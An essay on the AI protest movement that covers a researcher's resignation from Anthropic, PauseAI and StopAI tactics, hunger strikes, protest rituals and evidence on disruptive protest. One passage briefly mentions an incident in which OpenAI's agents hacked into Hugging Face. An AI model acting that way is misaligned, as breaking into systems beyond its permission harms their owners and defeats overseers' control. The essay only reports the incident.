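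People took Jacob Coxon's resignation seriously partly because it cost him money. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any shares, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left after four. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* contrasts him with earlier researchers who resigned over safety after their shares vested. When Anthropic went public in November, most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires.

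Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November he called them "blood money" but hesitated to give them up, saying he liked money. People mocked him online, and within days he promised to donate all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, according to AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Gandhi asked his followers to take a vow of poverty before they claimed to hear the voice of conscience. Coxon's case shows a practical reason for that vow, since his reluctance to give up the money exposed him to ridicule.

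Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague of Coxon's, leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI systems want what people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his public reply that Coxon was correct about insiders' beliefs and that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* adds that Hubinger put the risk within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

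Coxon was more careful in interviews than in his post. He told CNN that present models posed no risk of extinction, and he told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival. He feared what competition would do later. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets. He could point to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, but that was already public. His testimony is therefore important evidence that people who build AI are afraid, but it doesn't show that their fears are correct.

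Coxon's critics attacked him for his associations. He says he decided alone to leave, then took advice from friends and AI safety campaigners, who spread his statement. Some of their organisations have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Some AI enthusiasts consider the episode a plot to win regulation that suits the biggest companies. Asking friends for advice isn't a plot, but the accusation would have been harder to make against someone without those connections.

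If moral authority means getting outsiders to listen, Coxon had more of it than any earlier AI protester. Even Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia and thinks predictions of armageddon are irresponsible, said he admired Coxon's courage. About 100 people a week had been volunteering for PauseAI since the Hugging Face incident. In the week of the resignation, 681 people volunteered, according to *Pull the plug*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of another outlet's report. No blockade or hunger strike seems to have recruited as many.

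Coxon could also withdraw co-operation, which most opponents of a technology cannot do. Gene Sharp's theory fits AI companies quite well, because they depend on researchers who are scarce and could work elsewhere. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

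Scott Alexander, a writer popular with rationalists, objects to telling every worried employee to resign. He thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that without one, survival may depend on companies that take the danger seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people need a very good reason to help build something that might kill everyone, and that public resignations obviously work. "Obviously" overstates the evidence, since the tactic has had only one spectacular success. Coxon also had an easier choice than someone like Hubinger would, because Coxon worked on making models more capable and his departure took nobody away from safety research.

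### Experts, parents and people already harmed

Expert witnesses have much the same limits as Coxon. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* claims that the group's views echo a scientific consensus, and cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within three decades. Hinton is worth listening to, but he and the others PauseAI quotes don't amount to a consensus. XR lost credibility by overstating its science in the same way.

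Experts seem to do better with legislators, who can vote for laws, than with juries, who can only decide the case before them. Stuart Russell's evidence didn't persuade the jury at Wynd Kaufmyn's trial. ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, used the argument about extinction to get more than 100 British parliamentarians to support safety measures publicly.

Bereaved parents come closest to ACT UP's kind of authority. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters, killed himself in 2024. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes the case of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl who died after Instagram had shown her harmful material. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which now also covers chatbots. But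 Garcia's loss gives her authority only on chatbots and children, and she would have good reason to object if a group used her son's death to argue about superintelligence.

Individual victims' cases can also attract inaccurate claims. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a faulty face-recognition match. Waging Nonviolence (2025) credits the outcry over his case with forcing San Francisco to ban the technology, but the city had already passed its ban in May 2019. His case did change the rules in Detroit, where the police agreed in 2024 not to arrest people based on a match alone.

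The public responds much more readily to harms like these than to talk of extinction. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and measured how willing they were to act. The entrepreneur's essay reports the results as an index, on which environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index appears to score each topic relative to the most effective one, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for regulation, but people who sign a petition after a few minutes' reading may not be willing to sit in a doorway.

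*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) also recommends starting with nearer harms. It cites civil rights, climate and gun rights as causes whose campaigners changed policy by making the public care. But groups may not have to choose between immediate harms and existential risk. The entrepreneur's essay also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants, in which stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

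The essay goes too far when it compares PauseAI's 300 marchers in London with the 1,800 people whose petition stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes a minute rather than an afternoon, and a company can meet the residents' demand by building somewhere else. PauseAI's British branch uses other harms to introduce people to the subject, and it believes the group's name helps prevent drift because the name states the demand.

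For a lawful march, the extra people are probably worth the confused message, since an illustrator and a computer scientist need to agree on little more than slowing AI development. Civil disobedience needs a clearer message, because someone who blocks a door has to explain to a court, and to the people she inconvenienced, why she blocked that door.

### Mourning what hasn't happened

ACT UP carried Mark Fisher's body to a campaign office. AI protest groups can't do the same, because no one has died of the event they fear. They could stage a funeral for humanity, but passers-by would have to imagine even more than they did with XR's empty coffins, because XR could name species that had already gone extinct.

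AI protest groups could mourn real losses, such as an illustrator's trade or, if the family asked for it, a child who died after confiding in a chatbot. Political funerals worked partly because Fisher had planned his own. A ritual also doesn't have to involve mourning. The empty plates at Elliot Callender's Thanksgiving dinner needed hardly any explanation.

Rationalists already have a planned ceremony that has lasted. Raymond Arnold organised the first Secular Solstice in New York in 2011, and groups in several cities now hold one every December. People sing and listen to speeches, often about death and humanity's chances of survival, while the lights dim to darkness and then come back. Collins would be suspicious of a designed ritual, but regulars now know the songs. Nobody seems to have checked whether attending makes people readier to protest.

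Critics could easily portray people singing in the dark about the end of the world as a cult. British columnists called XR a death cult on weaker grounds, and AI groups are more vulnerable to the charge than XR was. Journalists have called the Zizians a cult. The small group broke with the Bay Area's rationalists, and prosecutors have charged several people associated with it over killings. AI protesters make a similar accusation against the AI companies. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* quotes the researcher David Krueger saying that some Anthropic employees had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", a reference to the mass poisoning at Jonestown.

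How a group treats members who doubt or leave matters more here than whether it sings. One reader commented at Transformer that AI safety organisations make newcomers feel crazy if they don't accept "the doom thinking". A single comment proves little, but any group could ask its former members whether they felt the same. A ceremony is also less likely to trap people if it is public, they can skip it without comment, and a stranger can tell what it means.

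Outsiders would have found the lawful protest outside Anthropic in November hard to understand. *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes signs such as "What did METR see?", which makes sense only to people who know that METR tests AI models. Another sign addressed the company like a disappointed friend: "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". One speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took the microphone back to explain that he meant shutting down only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli thought the event was far too friendly and feared that reporters would see it as a family squabble.

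### Fasting against a friend

Gandhi would have liked the friendliness more than Tadepalli did, because Gandhi thought one could fast only against somebody who cared. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* defended Reichstadter's choice of target in 2025 for nearly the same reason. The commenter thought OpenAI was more reckless, but that many of Anthropic's employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments inside the company.

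Reichstadter's language was less loving. When he ended his fast, he wrote of a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race (quoted in Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). But he had tried blockades first, so he could fairly claim to be fasting as a last resort. Michaël Trazzi's claim was weaker, since he could have spent months writing to Demis Hassabis first. He also said in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* that he was there to support Reichstadter, and Gandhi ruled out fasting in imitation of others.

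As far as anyone can tell, none of the strikers wanted anything for himself. A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* suspected that they secretly wanted to demonstrate "fealty" to fellow radicals. The critic also wrongly expected that hardly anyone outside the movement would notice. Sosis would say that groups learn whom to trust through displays of loyalty that require sacrifice. But if members start to compete over who can suffer more, someone may die trying to impress the others.

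All the hunger strikers also wanted a particular result, and Gandhi judged his own fast at Rajkot impure because he had wanted one too. None of these fasts met all of Gandhi's conditions for satyagraha. Callender's was the furthest from doing so, because he said openly that he was counting on bad publicity.

The fasts and protests may still have reached some of Anthropic's staff. Tadepalli quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who wrote that Dario Amodei had urged employees to stop listening to outside activists, probably because some of them were listening.

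### A community shared with the opponent

AI protest groups could easily adopt affinity groups, and Pull the Plug has begun to use something like them. In a report that Formosa Deportiva reposted, four members went from a bar near Waterloo Bridge to a hotel, where they interrupted a technology dinner with a banner. One was Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never done anything similar. Another came from the climate movement, and a third knew the campaign against nuclear weapons. Pull the Plug has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, which is enough to form dozens of such teams. No AI group has published a system of training and jail support like Seabrook's, but the groups have hardly needed one yet because their members have spent a total of one week in jail.

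Online contact can provide some of this support. During the 2025 hunger strikes, Reichstadter and Denys Sheremet talked by video between San Francisco and London. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) describes them comforting each other and the older man coaching the younger on his vitamins. Collins doubted that people could get a ritual's full effect through a screen, but these two clearly got some benefit from their calls. A chat server with thousands of members is less likely to provide such support, because most members would not notice if one of them stopped posting.

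XR's grief circles would also be easy to copy, and AI groups could use them. Emma told the reporter that it was easy to spiral into thinking it was too late. The hope that Stuart found among XR's members is harder to transfer, because it relied on always having something left to save, and extinction would leave nothing. An AI protester can reason that a smaller chance of disaster is better than a larger one, or that a delay gives everyone another year, but she will never see the probability fall.

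The rationalist and effective altruist communities are the nearest thing AI protesters have to a congregation. They existed before the protests, they have forums, shared houses and regular gatherings, and they would probably survive a failed campaign. But people who work at the AI companies belong to them too. Coxon went to rooftop parties in London with Logan Graham, who now runs Anthropic's tests for national security threats. In Montgomery, by contrast, segregation kept boycotters and bus company managers in separate churches.

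Tadepalli's experience organising the University of California's 2022 graduate student strike offers a way round this. Most of the students liked their own supervisors and worried about hurting them. The organisers explained, without softening their message, that the strike was collective, not personal, and the professors he talked to understood. The comparison is imperfect because students could stop teaching and marking, while most people outside Anthropic have no work there to stop.

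This culture also makes the groups narrow. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the crowd at the San Francisco march in March 2026 as mostly men, very earnest and nearly all white. Effective altruists also tend to ask whether an hour or a dollar could do more good elsewhere. That habit is admirable in a donor, but, as Durkheim would have seen, it makes almost any single arrest or visit to a prisoner look like a poor use of an afternoon.

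Money from the industry is another problem. An anonymous funder who works in AI backs Pull the Plug, and technology insiders pay for several other campaigns. If Coxon keeps his promise, safety organisations will profit from OpenAI's success. The Montgomery ministers could defy the city partly because their own congregations paid them. AI groups can't afford to refuse these gifts, but they could name their large donors and collect small subscriptions from members, as PauseAI's French branch does. Donors may have good reasons to want privacy, but a movement that accuses companies of secrecy will find it awkward to defend keeping their names private.

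### Does disruption help?

The best evidence that a radical flank can help moderates comes from two experiments with 2,772 participants in all (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and about another group whose tactics and aims the researchers varied. When the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect.

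The radicals who produce this benefit lose support themselves. In six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. The findings are compatible if the public distinguishes radicals from moderates, but if it doesn't, the moderates may lose support too.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues tested the effect during Just Stop Oil's week of disruption on the M25 in November 2022, surveying about 1,400 people before and after it. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose by between two and three percentage points, and it tended to rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, and a United Nations climate conference was under way at the same time. Social Change Lab, which ran the surveys, also noticed signs of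 polarisation. People can also think better of Friends of the Earth without supporting any new climate policy.

Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates. That puts AI groups at a disadvantage. Friends of the Earth had been famous for decades before protesters glued themselves to motorways, but few people could explain the difference between StopAI, PauseAI and Stop the AI Race. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, reporters asked both StopAI and PauseAI about the suspect.

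No published experiment seems to have tested disruptive tactics in AI protests. Social Change Lab compared messages in its 2026 trial, and had also sought $52,750 in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* for a plan to compare messages. The lab's Cathy Rogers told Transformer that a main lesson from the climate movement was to use a variety of tactics. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a small group decide which tactic to choose.

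PauseAI's case for staying within the law rests on trust. A pause would need the agreement of ministers, rival governments and engineers, who have to believe that the people asking for it act in good faith. PauseAI's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers used to work in the industry, so they know that engineers can change their minds, and that few people do so while being insulted. Lawful protest is also open to people who can't risk arrest, such as nurses, recent immigrants and parents with sole custody. PauseAI considers personal attacks wrong even if they would help. Since the attack on Altman's home, a group that has never broken the law can also tell a frightened public exactly where it stands on violence.

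StopAI starts from the same forecast and asks people to act on it. "We are in an emergency," Reichstadter wrote in 2025. "Let us act as if this emergency is real." People who warn of an emergency but keep to routine procedures will not convince many others. StopAI argues that the companies are imposing the risk now, without anyone's consent, and by autumn 2026 President Trump wanted them to police themselves. Protesters can't outspend an industry whose allies have a $125 million political fund, but four people in a doorway can get on the evening news. Reichstadter told KTVU that the blockade in November was a first step towards mass action. XR also started with only a few arrests, six months before its first mass occupation of London.

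Much of this dispute depends on how much time people have. Building trust with governments takes years, and if Coxon's dates are right, there may not be enough time. But civil disobedience needs many participants to do more than attract attention, and StopAI, which has existed since 2024, has not recruited them. PauseAI gained hundreds of volunteers in one week without breaking any law, though more because of bad news and a resignation than because of its own methods.

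### When the forecast is wrong

A group that binds its members closely may find it harder to admit a mistake. Sosis thinks sacred rules last because nobody can check them against results. That helps preserve a ban on coffee, but treating a prediction the same way is dangerous because events can prove it wrong. Coxon has said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If they aren't, a member who has gone to jail and lost friends over that date will find it very hard to say so.

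The classic study of this problem is less reliable than people think. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and two colleagues, reported that members of a small American group tried harder to win converts after a flood they expected in December 1954 didn't come. Thomas Kelly, who went through the archives, argued in 2025 that the group soon broke up and that the researchers had interfered with it. People can evidently abandon a failed prophecy, though the group may not survive.

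StopAI has already dropped one failed claim, its early warning about large models. Its wider forecast of a deadly catastrophe is harder to test, because both sides would expect no deaths in the years before it. Protesters are not the only ones at risk of stubbornness, since employees at AI companies also have reasons to avoid changing their minds, including shares worth millions.

AI groups can reduce that risk by choosing carefully what to treat as sacred. Members can promise never to hurt anyone and always to visit one another in jail, and neither promise would need revising if superintelligence turned out to be thirty years away. They can keep the forecast out of the songs. Instead, they can write it down with a date and a list of what would change their minds, then meet every year to review it. Rationalists are used to putting numbers on their beliefs, so this may be the one practice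 AI groups would find easier than a church would. Callender's list of conditions already includes one such test, the new theory of how agents make decisions.

Groups also need a role for members who change their minds. A member who no longer expects extinction could still drive others home from the police station, and she will voice her doubts sooner if she knows she won't lose her friends. A demand that doesn't depend on a date also helps. Pull the Plug's demand for citizens' assemblies would make as much sense in thirty years as it does now, although an assembly might hear all the evidence and vote to continue building AI.
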